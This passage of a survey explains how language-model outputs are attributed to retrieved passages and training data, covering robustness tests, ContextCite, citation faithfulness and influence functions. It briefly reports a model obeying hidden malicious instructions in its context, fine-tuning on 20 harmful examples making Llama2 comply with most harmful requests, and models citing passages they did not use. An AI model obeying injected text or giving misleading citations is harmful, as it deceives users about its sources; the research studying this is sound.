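| Paraphrase by another model | 87.6 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 86.4 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Sentences reversed | 89.3 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 90.8 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| HTML | 87.0 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 84.5 | 11.9 | 3.7 |
| Markdown | 92.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 92.2 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
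| Timestamp before the model's cutoff | 94.9 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 95.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

HTML lowered Llama's accuracy from 63.9% to 55.8%. Most other changes helped about as often as they hurt. These rates were similar for questions that the models could not answer alone, although accuracy on those was much lower. Yang and colleagues conclude that this kind of robustness does not depend on what the model already knows.

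The robustness rate can make a model look more reliable than it is, because it counts answers as robust if they are wrong both before and after a passage is changed. For questions outside Mistral's knowledge and passages without the answer, the rate was 98% or higher for every change. The rate may also slightly exaggerate the effect of the changes, because the models chose words with a little randomness and some answers might have changed on a second run with the same passage.

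Larger models do better but still fail on some pairs. For a smaller benchmark, Yang and colleagues picked pairs on which both Mistral and Llama had been inconsistent. GPT-4o was robust on only 89% of these pairs when the change was an added Twitter link. In the Qwen2.5 series, robustness mostly rose with size up to 32 billion parameters, then fell at 72 billion for style, source and logic. Explicit reasoning did not solve the problem either. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 84.5% on style changes, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, scored 96.5%.

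Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on more than 30,000 examples to give the correct answer whichever version of the passage it was given. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on the correct answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to prefer the correct answer to a wrong one.

| Robustness rate (%) | Style | Source | Logic | Format | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
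| Wikipedia benchmark, before training | 10.0 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 94.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 96.5 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| After DPO | 96.5 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Web benchmark, before training | 87.5 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 90.8 | 97.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 88.5 | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.3 | 99.0 |
| After DPO | 94.5 | 94.5 | 97.3 | 95.8 | 98.0 |

The jump from 10% to 96.5% is so large mainly because the Wikipedia benchmark consists of pairs on which this model had failed. On the web benchmark, a fairer test with new questions and passages from Bing, DPO raised the average from about 92% to 96%. The 94% for metadata before training is odd, since the model was supposed to have failed on those pairs too. Either the pairs were selected differently for metadata, or most of those failures were chance variation that did not recur.

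These results show limits to what a retrieved passage can explain to a reader. Both versions of the passage state the answer, and nothing in their content shows why the model found it in one and missed it in the other.

### Passages that do not answer the question

Real searches also return irrelevant passages. *MUDDLE* (2026) summarises three early, seemingly conflicting findings about their effect. Shi and colleagues (2023) found that irrelevant text easily distracts language models. Yoran and colleagues found that the harm depends on how the irrelevant text relates to the question. Cuconasu and colleagues, in *The Power of Noise* (2024), found that some off-topic documents can even help.

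Yoran and colleagues' finding partly reconciles the other two. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", a passage about Sydney suggests the wrong city, while a passage about beekeeping suggests no city. This would explain why unrelated text can be harmless, but not why it would help. A retriever chooses passages that are similar to the question, so its mistakes will tend to resemble the Sydney passage. An experiment that adds random text may therefore underestimate the harm that retrieval mistakes do in a real system.

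*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) measured how retrieval changes models' scores on questions they could already answer without it, where the starting score is 100% by definition. Adding ordinary retrieved passages lowered the score by 51.2 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 64.0 points for one with 1.5 billion. Even with ideal ("oracle") retrieval, the scores fell by 41.6 and 57.0 points, respectively.

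The 7-billion-parameter model could answer only 18.5% of the questions alone. Retrieval improved its score on the remaining 81.5% by 8.0 points, so the overall effect was slightly negative:

$$0.815\times 8.0-0.185\times 51.2\approx -3.0 \text{ points}$$

The paper suggests that in models below 7 billion parameters, adding a passage causes the loss whatever the passage's quality, because the difference between ordinary and ideal retrieval was not statistically significant. This evidence is weak, since the smallest model lost 7 points less with ideal passages. Answers also had to match the reference answer exactly to count as correct, so some of the lost answers may have been correct but worded differently. The larger model lost less, so the loss is probably smaller in the largest models of 2026.

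The prompt can affect answers as much as the passage does. In the SURE experiments, when the passage lacked the answer, Mistral correctly answered only about 11% of its known questions and Llama only about 4% of its own. But Yang and colleagues had told the models to extract the answer from the passage and reply with a fixed code if it was not there. A model that followed this instruction would score zero even if the passage did not distract it.

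### Random removals and a fitted model

The obvious way to find out which parts of the input an answer depends on is to remove one sentence at a time and measure the effect, but this takes a separate run of the model for every sentence. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) showed that far fewer runs can be enough.

ContextCite starts from a response that the model has already written and splits the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences. It then deletes a random set of sources, so that each one has an even chance of staying, and computes the probability that the model would give the same response from what is left. After repeating this with, say, 32 random sets, it fits a linear formula to the results. Let $v_i$ be 1 if source $i$ stayed in and 0 if it was removed, and let $p(v)$ be the probability of the original response:

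$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i v_i$$

The left side is the log odds of the response. Log odds suit a sum because, unlike a probability, they have no upper or lower limit. The weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$, and a high score means that removing the source makes the response much less likely.

In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, the context had 98 sentences and they ran only 32 removals. Ordinary regression can't find 98 weights, one per sentence, from 32 measurements, so they used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and in this example it depended mainly on two.

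To check the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the $k$ highest-scoring sources together and measured the drop in the log probability of the response:

$$\text{drop}_k=\log p(\text{response}\mid\text{all sources})-\log p(\text{response}\mid\text{top } k \text{ removed})$$

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the log-probability drops by $\log 8\approx 2.1$. The ContextCite paper also tested whether the scores could predict the effect of new random removals. The tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset, with up to 1,000 examples from each. With 32 removals, ContextCite consistently matched or beat the alternatives, which included attention weights, gradients and removing one source at a time. Attention weights came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.

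One alternative, a nearest-neighbour method, turned each source and the generated statement into vectors and ranked the sources by cosine similarity. Its poorer result shows that the sentence most similar to an answer is often not the one the answer most depends on. The test favours methods based on removal, but a causal explanation should predict the effect of removal.

ContextCite can also find sources that influenced an answer without supporting it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence should still get a high score, even though no passage supports the statement. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked the hidden text first more than 95% of the time.

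A high score is also ambiguous, because the method measures the probability of one exact wording. Without the source, the model might state the same fact in different words, making the original response less likely even though the model did not need the source for the fact.

### Two passages that each suffice

Suppose passages A and B both give the year a bridge opened. The table shows the probability that the model states the right year in three imaginary cases.

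| Passages in the input | Either passage is enough | Both are needed | Model can answer without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| B only | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If two retrieved passages, A and B, are each enough to produce the answer, removing only one of them doesn't change it. Someone who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, just as if the model had answered from its parameters. Only removing both passages at once would distinguish these two cases.

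ContextCite does better than removing one passage at a time, because some of its random sets leave out both passages. Suppose the answer has probability 0.95 when either passage is present and 0.05 when neither is, which correspond to log odds of 2.94 and −2.94. Adding A then raises the log odds by 5.89 when B is absent and by nothing when B is present. Ignoring the LASSO penalty, A's weight is the average of these two effects, 2.94, and so is B's. Without B, A's weight would be 5.89, so a duplicate halves a passage's weight even though the passage is still sufficient on its own.

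If both passages are needed, the weights are also 2.94 each, because adding A helps only when B is present. A reader can't tell from the scores alone whether two passages repeat each other or are both needed.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, has the same limitation. It averages what each passage adds over every possible order of adding them. In both cases, A and B get 0.45 each. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses it because documents that contribute equally get equal value and the values add up to the whole. But calculating it exactly requires the result for every subset of passages, which means 32 for five passages and more than a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore describes exact calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents.

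Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often redundancy misleads removal tests in long documents with charts and tables. They gave each model six pages that included a fact and a copy of it elsewhere. They first masked the location that the benchmark listed as the source, and then every copy they had identified. These are the results for questions that each model had answered correctly with nothing masked:

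| Model | Questions | Still correct, listed source masked | Still correct, all copies masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

For 41% to 56% of these answers, masking the listed source made no difference, but masking every copy made the answer wrong. Masking only the listed source would not have shown that these answers depended on the fact. The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues chose the cases because they had copies, so the percentages do not apply to documents in general. Some answers also stayed correct after the full masking because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

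Copies are common enough to matter. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions in the main sample had an exact copy of a needed fact outside the listed source, and in financial reports about half did. In a second benchmark, which gives the model a list of retrieved candidates, 52% of questions had at least one fact that more than one candidate supported. Searching by closeness makes this likely because two passages that state the same fact are often both close to the question. A language model produced the labels, but two people checked a sample of 60 questions and mostly agreed with them.

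Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on these pages with Qwen3-4B. When a fact had copies, the listed source scored about a third as high as in cases without copies. All the copies together scored about as high as a single source normally would, much as in the bridge example.

One remedy is to search for copies automatically and mask them all at once. In three of the models, this closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking every known copy, even though the search found only about half of the pages that contained copies. But removing every copy tests only whether the answer depends on the fact. If A and B both state it, no combination of removals can show which of them the model used.

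### Correct citations that are not faithful

Many RAG systems ask the model to cite a passage for each statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement. They use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model produces a statement such as "The capital of Germany is Berlin" from its parameters and then cites a passage that happens to agree. The reader sees the same output as if the model had taken the fact from the passage.

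Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation. The model first answered questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited its sources. They then took a short cited phrase from the answer, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document. They ran the model again and checked whether it now cited the altered document for that phrase.

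| Document that received the phrase | Cited in the second run |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| Document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer. The test measures how often a citation moves when a new document contains the right words. It does not measure faithfulness, although Wallat and colleagues write that up to 57% of citations lack it. The original passage stayed in the input, so the model could have taken the fact from there and cited the wrong passage. The results are good evidence that the model places citations partly by matching words, but much weaker evidence that it answered from its parameters.

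Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control that used the same passages without the planted words. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

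They counted a citation only if it belonged to the matching sentence in the new answer. When they planted words in retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the model switched to citing those passages for 14.0% of statements on Natural Questions, the dataset Wallat and colleagues used. The rates on three other datasets were 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9%. These rates are far below 57%, but the models and counting methods differ too much to say why.

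The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. Counting any citation of the altered passage gave a rate of 79% to 90%. Without the planted words, the rate was 100%, because the researchers had selected those passages for being cited. Counting only citations in the matching sentence, the rate fell to 11% to 20%. Whether the original 55% has the same problem depends on how strictly Wallat and colleagues matched citations to statements.

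Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading of their results. Planting the claim puts its words in the altered passage, so a model told to answer from the passages could be following that instruction when it cites the altered one. They did not check by hand how often this applies.

### Training models to cite what they used

Rewarding correct answers does not seem to improve citations. Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Search-R1 and ReSearch moved their citations to the planted text about as often as the original model. R-Search did so slightly more often on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant on only one (3.0 percentage points). The study could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, so it may have missed smaller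 improvements. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they were trained to search for their own.

This is unsurprising, since an agent earns the same reward for a right answer whichever passage it cites. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards the citation itself, using two removal tests. If the cited text is necessary, the model should no longer give the same response without it, and if the text is sufficient, the model should give the same response with nothing else in the context. Chuang and colleagues used this reward to choose the best of several candidate citations and to train the model further. It raised citation F1, which combines precision and recall, by up to 5.3 points on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of long-form question answering. This improvement does not show whether the citations would stay in place in a planting test.

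Redundancy is also a problem for the SelfCite reward. In the bridge example, if either passage is enough, citing A alone passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test, because the model can still find the year in B. Citing both passages passes both tests, so the reward is higher for listing every copy, including any the model did not use. If the model can answer without the passages, no citation passes the necessity test, although a reader may still want one to check the year.

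## Whether the nearest training examples are the influential ones

An ordinary language model doesn't retrieve anything when it answers, so there is no datastore entry to trace and no passage to remove from its input. Its training text shaped the answer earlier, by changing the weights. A developer can still search that text for the examples closest to an output, as Steerling-8B does, but the search will always return examples, whether or not they helped produce the output. Training data attribution instead scores training examples by their contribution to the output.

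### Retraining without one example

The most direct test is to train the model again without the example and see what changes. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, write this target, which Koh and Liang proposed in 2017, as

$$\Delta_i=\ell(z_{\text{test}};\hat\theta_{-i})-\ell(z_{\text{test}};\hat\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, the negative log of the probability that the model gives to an output. The weights $\hat\theta$ come from training on the full training set, and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ from training on all of it except example $i$. If $\Delta_i$ is positive, the loss is higher without example $i$, so the example made the output more likely, and if $\Delta_i$ is negative, the example made it less likely.

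The calculation needs a separate training run for each training example, which rules it out for a large model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point to two further problems in *Under the Influence*. First, training is partly random, so the loss differs between runs even on the same data. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 and removing one example raises it by 0.001, measuring that rise with a standard error of half its size would take about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. Second, removing single examples misses the combined effect of a group, just as removing one of two sufficient passages misses their combined effect.

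### Two cheaper scores

Representation similarity compares vectors from the trained network:

$$s(z_{\text{test}},z_i)=\cos\big(h(z_{\text{test}}),\,h(z_i)\big)$$

In experiments on language models, $h$ is often the last layer's vector at the final token. Computing the score takes one forward pass through the network per example. The score's definition doesn't involve training, so it applies equally to text the model never saw.

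An influence function estimates $\Delta_i$ without retraining. It starts by giving example $i$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the average training loss over $N$ examples. At the minimum, calculus gives the rate at which the best weights move:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i)$$

Removing the example amounts to setting $\varepsilon=-1/N$, so by the chain rule

$$\Delta_i\approx\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i)$$

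The gradient $\nabla\ell(z_i)$ gives how fast the loss on the training example changes with each weight, and so how hard the example pulls on that weight. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes the curvature of that loss. Multiplying the gradient by $H^{-1}$ converts the pull into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss is flatter. The gradient on the left converts that change into a change in the loss on the test output.

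The two scores can diverge even in a model with a single weight. It predicts the same number $\theta$ for every case, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, so $H=1$. Trained on the values 0, 4, 5 and 11, it predicts their mean, 5. The test value is 6.

| Training value | Distance from test value | Estimated change in loss | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
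| 11 | 5 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 6 | −1.25 | −0.28 |

The nearest training value has no influence, because the model already predicts it exactly and removing it leaves the mean at 5. The distant 11 pulled the prediction up towards 6. The influence function identifies the 11 as influential but badly misestimates the size of its effect, because it assumes a small change and removing one of four examples is a large one.

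In a real network the two scores overlap. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, split the influence function into a similarity term and two terms for how strongly each example's loss depends on the model's output. The split is easy to see in a language model's last layer. Write $h$ for the context's vector, $p$ for the predicted probabilities and $r=p-e_y$ for the error, where $e_y$ is 1 at the actual next word and 0 elsewhere. Leaving out the curvature, the product of two examples' gradients for that layer is

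$$(r\cdot r')\,(h\cdot h')$$

The second factor is representation similarity in its inner-product form. The first compares the errors. Take the earlier example in which a network gives "Sydney" 0.45 and "Canberra" 0.40, and treat the remaining 0.15 as one word. Two training examples have exactly the same context vector as the test case, whose right answer is "Canberra". If a training example continues with "Canberra", the first factor is 0.585. If it continues with "Sydney", the factor is −0.465. Closeness between contexts scores the two examples equally, although one raised the probability of the answer and the other lowered it. (The difference can show up if the vector also covers the answer, as it does in most of the fine-tuning experiments below.)

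### Minimal tests for similar examples

Hanawa and colleagues proposed three minimal tests that any example-based explanation should pass. They ran the tests with logistic regression and small neural networks on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, but did not retrain the models with individual examples removed.

The first test compares a trained network with one whose weights are random. If a score ranks the training examples in much the same order for both, it can't explain what the trained network does. The second test requires the top-ranked example to have the label that the model predicted. The third uses a network trained on two large classes, made by merging the original classes at random, and requires the top-ranked example to come from the same original class as the test case. An explanation would fail this test if, for example, it gave a frog as the reason for calling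 a cat an animal.

| Score | Differs from random network | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of gradients | yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Cosine of last-layer vectors | yes | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Euclidean distance of last-layer vectors | yes | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine of vectors from all layers | not on every dataset | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Inner product of last-layer vectors | not on every dataset | 57.9% | 28.4% |
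| Influence function | yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Influence function in cosine form | yes | 77.9% | 65.9% |

The low scores come from vector length. An influence function is an inner product of two curvature-adjusted gradients, so long vectors tend to score highly, as they do in an inner product of text representations. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few training images with extremely long gradients ranked highest for many test images, regardless of class. Replacing the inner product with cosine similarity doubles the influence function's same-class score.

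These results provide little evidence about influence itself. In the one-weight model, the most influential value was also the most unusual one, and a very long gradient can mean that an example moved the weights a lot. An influence function that picks such examples may correctly identify what changed the model, even if its choices look absurd to a user. Hanawa and colleagues present the second and third tests as tests of plausibility, meaning whether users would find the explanation convincing. The gradient cosine's near-perfect class score also follows partly from how the measure is defined. For logistic regression, they show that it contains the cosine between the two errors, which cannot be negative when the labels match.

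### Harmful examples in fine-tuning data

Similarity has done best in experiments where the influential examples share an obvious property with the output. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.3 on small datasets with known categories. One test mixed 20 examples of harmful replies with harmless ones. The others grouped examples by type of emotion, sentence transformation or arithmetic problem. The table gives the percentage of test examples whose top-ranked training example was of the same kind. For influence, it gives the best result from three gradient methods, one of which ignores curvature.

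| Test | Llama2: similarity | Llama2: influence | Mistral: similarity | Mistral: influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, half of the data | 97.5 | 95.0 | 100 | 92.5 |
| Harmful, 8% of the data | 97.7 | 7.3 | 96.0 | 21.2 |
| Emotion | 88.5 | 33.2 | 92.2 | 43.8 |
| Sentence transformation | 100 | 39.0 | 100 | 54.1 |
| Arithmetic | 100 | 99.0 | 100 | 96.0 |

The top example alone doesn't show how good the rest of the ranking is. When 8% of the data was harmful, ranking by similarity put only about half of the harmful examples in the top 20 for Llama2, and 16% of them for Mistral.

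Li and colleagues assumed that the training examples that influence a reply are those of the same kind. That is reasonable for harmful replies, since fine-tuning on harmless data alone left Llama2 safe, while adding the 20 harmful examples made it comply with about 90% of harmful requests. This result shows that the 20 were influential as a group, but it gives no reason to believe that the nearest of them mattered more than the other 19. Harmful requests also resemble one another, so the assumption favours any method that selects examples by similarity.

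In one experiment that did involve retraining, Li and colleagues collected the top-ranked examples for all the validation cases and fine-tuned new models on those alone. For emotions and sentence transformations, the examples chosen by similarity produced better models than those chosen by influence. On arithmetic, the methods were about equal. This is evidence that similarity selects good training data for a task, but it doesn't establish that similarity finds the causes of a particular output.

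Li and colleagues offer three reasons for the failure of influence functions. The first is that the formula can reduce to comparing gradients. A large network's Hessian usually can't be inverted as it stands, so developers add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal, and if the curvature is small compared with $\lambda$, the inverse is nearly $I/\lambda$. Methods with and without curvature did give similar results here. Li and colleagues derive this reduction from the Hessian's low rank, but by their own error term the curvature must also be small relative to $\lambda$. The second reason is that it is unclear when fine-tuning has converged, and the gradients are unstable.

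The third objection is that a change in weights may not correspond to a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved Llama2's weights by a distance of 0.13 and raised its rate of harmful replies by about 91 percentage points. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved them by the same distance but changed the rate by only 0.24 percentage points. This is a weak objection to the formula, because the formula multiplies the movement of the weights by the test output's gradient, so two movements of equal length in different directions can get very different scores.

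### Scores checked against retrained models

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, tested attribution scores against retrained models. They drew 100 random subsets of a fine-tuning dataset, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on each one, and recorded each model's loss on every test example. They then used each attribution method to predict which subsets would give the lowest loss on each example. The result is the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, averaged over the test examples and multiplied by 100.

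| Score | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the model's last-layer vectors | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.89 | 11.94 | 3.86 |
| Similarity in GTE-Small, a general text-embedding model | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 26.80 | 7.65 |
| TF-IDF word overlap | 2.52 | 7.24 | 5.24 | 24.94 | 9.98 |
| LoGra, an influence function | 19.75 | 12.38 | 14.88 | 26.82 | 18.45 |
| AirRep | 21.11 | 22.58 | 15.14 | 46.08 | 26.23 |

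On the first three datasets, which cover standard language tasks and general instructions, closeness in the model's own vector space was almost unrelated to the effect of training. Closeness predicted the effect much better on SafeRLHF, where each reply is either safe or unsafe, and general text similarity performed about as well there as the influence function. When one broad property of the training data drives the output, similar texts usually share that property, which may be why Li and colleagues got such good results from similarity.

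AirRep is Sun and colleagues' own method. It keeps the idea of ranking by closeness but learns from retraining what should count as close. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each. For pairs of subsets, they trained a small encoder, starting from GTE-Small, to give the higher score to the subset that produced the lower loss. The score of a subset $S$ for a test example $x$ is

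$$f(x,S)=\text{Enc}(x)\cdot\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\,\text{Enc}(z_i),\qquad \alpha_i\propto\exp\big(|\text{Enc}(x)\cdot\text{Enc}(z_i)|\big)$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ let a few relevant examples count for more than hundreds of irrelevant ones. Training the encoder without these weights raised the average from 7.65 to 19.82, and adding them raised it to 26.23, so most of the gain came from changing the vectors. The same encoder worked for larger Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, where it roughly matched the best gradient methods with far less computation per example.

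An average correlation of 0.26 is still modest, partly because training runs vary randomly in ways no score could predict. The test also evaluates whole subsets, so it does not show that AirRep's top-ranked example mattered more than its tenth.

When Sun and colleagues repeated Hanawa and colleagues' class test on SafeRLHF, GTE-Small's top example had the same safety label as the test case 90.6% of the time, compared with 87.2% for AirRep. Yet AirRep predicted the effects of retraining far better, scoring 46 against GTE-Small's 27. The class test therefore can't stand in for retraining, because a method can be better at finding examples of the right kind but worse at finding influential ones.

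### The passage that states a fact

For a factual answer, the obvious training example to show a reader is a passage that states the fact. BM25, a word-matching method, is hard to beat at finding such passages. Sindlinger and colleagues recount that Akyürek and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model mT5 on facts it had not known, and that BM25 traced those facts to their sources better than either a gradient method or vector similarity. TrackStar, an influence method by Chang and colleagues (2024) that scales to the training data of large language models, was also worse than BM25 at this task. Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found passages supporting a fact in an influence function's top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

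These results count against influence functions only if the passage that states a fact is also the one that most changed the prediction, which is not necessarily true. If hundreds of training passages state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, each one may matter very little. A passage that only makes "Warsaw" a more likely word in sentences about Poland might matter more. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models recalled facts although the two entities had never appeared together in the training text. That study attributed the correct answers to a general preference for certain words and to transfer from related facts, so the answers came from training text that did not state the facts themselves.

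The way researchers build these tests also favours BM25. A passage that states a fact usually repeats the names in the question, so a method that counts shared words can find it without any information about the model. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for this bias in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution in language models that covers selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best at all three tasks, and simple baselines that do no attribution were sometimes good enough.

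Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test that depends less on the assumption. They removed from the training text every sentence that contained either a particular fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, or a particular grammatical pattern, such as "the boy hurt himself". They trained one GPT-2-style model on the full text and another on the reduced text, with between 68 million and 5.6 billion training tokens. If only the first model scored the correct sentence higher than an incorrect one, it had learned the difference from the removed sentences. They then tested whether three gradient methods could find those sentences.

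On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern, and how often they did varied with the property, the model and the method. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a training example can score highly because of some other feature it shares with the query. To reduce this effect, they also ranked examples by the difference between each example's influence on the correct sentence and on the incorrect one, which largely cancels out whatever the two sentences have in common. The same subtraction would work for representation similarity, and a developer could use it to check whether a neighbour is close because of the answer or because of the text around it.

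### Twelve scores, four kinds of information

If similarity and influence functions both measured a training example's effect, they should rank the examples in roughly the same order. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026), Schoenegger and Roth checked whether the rankings from 12 methods agree.

| Source of information | Methods |
|---|---|
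| Gradients | raw, scaled to length one, adjusted for the optimiser, adjusted for curvature |
| The model's own states | last token's vector, average over tokens, summary of attention patterns |
| Separate embedding models | Qwen3-Embedding-8B, llama-embed-nemotron-8b |
| Shared words | BM25, TF-IDF, Jaccard overlap |

The experiments used seven base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families. Each was fine-tuned separately on five tasks (general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing), which made 35 fine-tuned models. The methods were compared on 1,000 random documents for each fine-tuned model.

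Methods that use the same source of information mostly produced similar rankings, but this agreement did not extend across sources. The rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding models was negligible, considerably lower than the modest correlation between gradients and similarity that Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found earlier on BERT. The pattern changed little across base models, so it is unlikely to be specific to one network.

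Schoenegger and Roth also used a more lenient test. They drew 2,000 random pairs of training documents for each test example and measured how often one method's scores predicted which document in a pair another method ranked higher. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only between methods with the same source. Among methods with different sources, only pairings of shared words with embedding models exceeded 0.65.

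From this they suggest that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents even when their full rankings are barely correlated. The design of the test makes that doubtful. The predictor is a logistic regression with one input and no intercept, fitted separately for each test example, so all it can do is copy the first method's order or reverse it. Kendall's $\tau$, one of the rank correlations they report, is the share of pairs that two methods order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. The accuracy must therefore be close to

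$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}$$

An accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.5 or −0.5. If the accuracy is high and the average correlation is near zero, the two methods probably agree on some test examples and rank documents in opposite orders on others. Schoenegger and Roth report this combination for gradient similarity and the curvature-adjusted method. A developer who used one in place of the other would sometimes get the least important documents first.

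They also read the five nearest documents under four of the methods for 60 comparisons, using the Olmo 3 models. BM25 often matched documents that shared a prompt template, such as an instruction to answer as a certain persona, even though these templates recur across unrelated examples. The study treats two documents as close under BM25 if they have similar BM25 scores against the rest of the training data, so ordinary BM25 search might behave a little differently. The other three methods sometimes put refusals of unsafe requests next to statements of the model's knowledge cut-off date. In the mathematics data, some neighbours had in common only that they broke a problem into steps.

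Shared templates, like shared steps, may be a good reason for closeness, because a template that appears in thousands of training examples may well have shaped how the model replies. Only retraining could show which shared features mattered, and Schoenegger and Roth did none. For ground truth they refer to earlier work, including a 2026 paper by Sun and colleagues, which is the AirRep study under its later publication date. Schoenegger and Roth's results show that most of these methods can't be interchangeable measures of influence, but not which one is right.

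They also warn that, because the methods disagree, someone with a claim to defend, for instance about whose text a model learned from, could try several methods and report the one whose result supports the claim.

### Useful without being the cause

A defender of similarity can argue that it doesn't need to find causes, because a developer removing harmful training data needs to find the harmful examples regardless of which ones did the damage. Similarity search also takes little compute. When Sun and colleagues selected 1,000 training examples for each of FLAN's 66 tasks, TF-IDF and GTE-Small both beat random selection. The gradient methods chose better examples, but selecting them took longer than training on the full data.

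The reply is sound for those uses, but it doesn't carry over to explanation. If a company tells an author that a model's paragraph did not come from her book because other books were closer, it has told her only about text similarity. Based on the evidence from FLAN, Alpaca and Tulu, she can infer almost nothing from that about what the training did.

Influence functions are also an unreliable reference point. Their formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the curvature there is positive in every direction, but large networks usually satisfy neither condition. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the standard fixes make the formula solvable but shift it towards measuring something other than the effect of leaving an example out. Ley and colleagues add that the estimates can fail to match the results of retraining and can depend on the network's depth and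 width, the batch size and the order of the data. They give this as part of their case for PRISM, which limits the calculation to its prototypes. A low correlation between similarity and an influence function may therefore reflect errors in both.

A disagreement between nearest neighbours and retrained models is harder to dismiss, and fine-tuning takes little enough compute that a developer can check for one. The developer can remove an output's nearest examples, fine-tune several times, and compare the output's probability with its probability in runs that lack the same number of random examples. Rajani and colleagues' removal test on BERT did not check individual outputs in this way. Nobody can run this comparison for every output of a large model originally trained on trillions of tokens, so using nearest neighbours from that training data to explain an output remains a guess about influence.

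## Whether retrieved examples help people understand a model

Even a list of the training examples that shaped an output is of little use if readers learn nothing from it. User studies test whether people learn from the examples by giving them a task that should be easier if they understand the model or can check its answers.

### Predicting what the model will do

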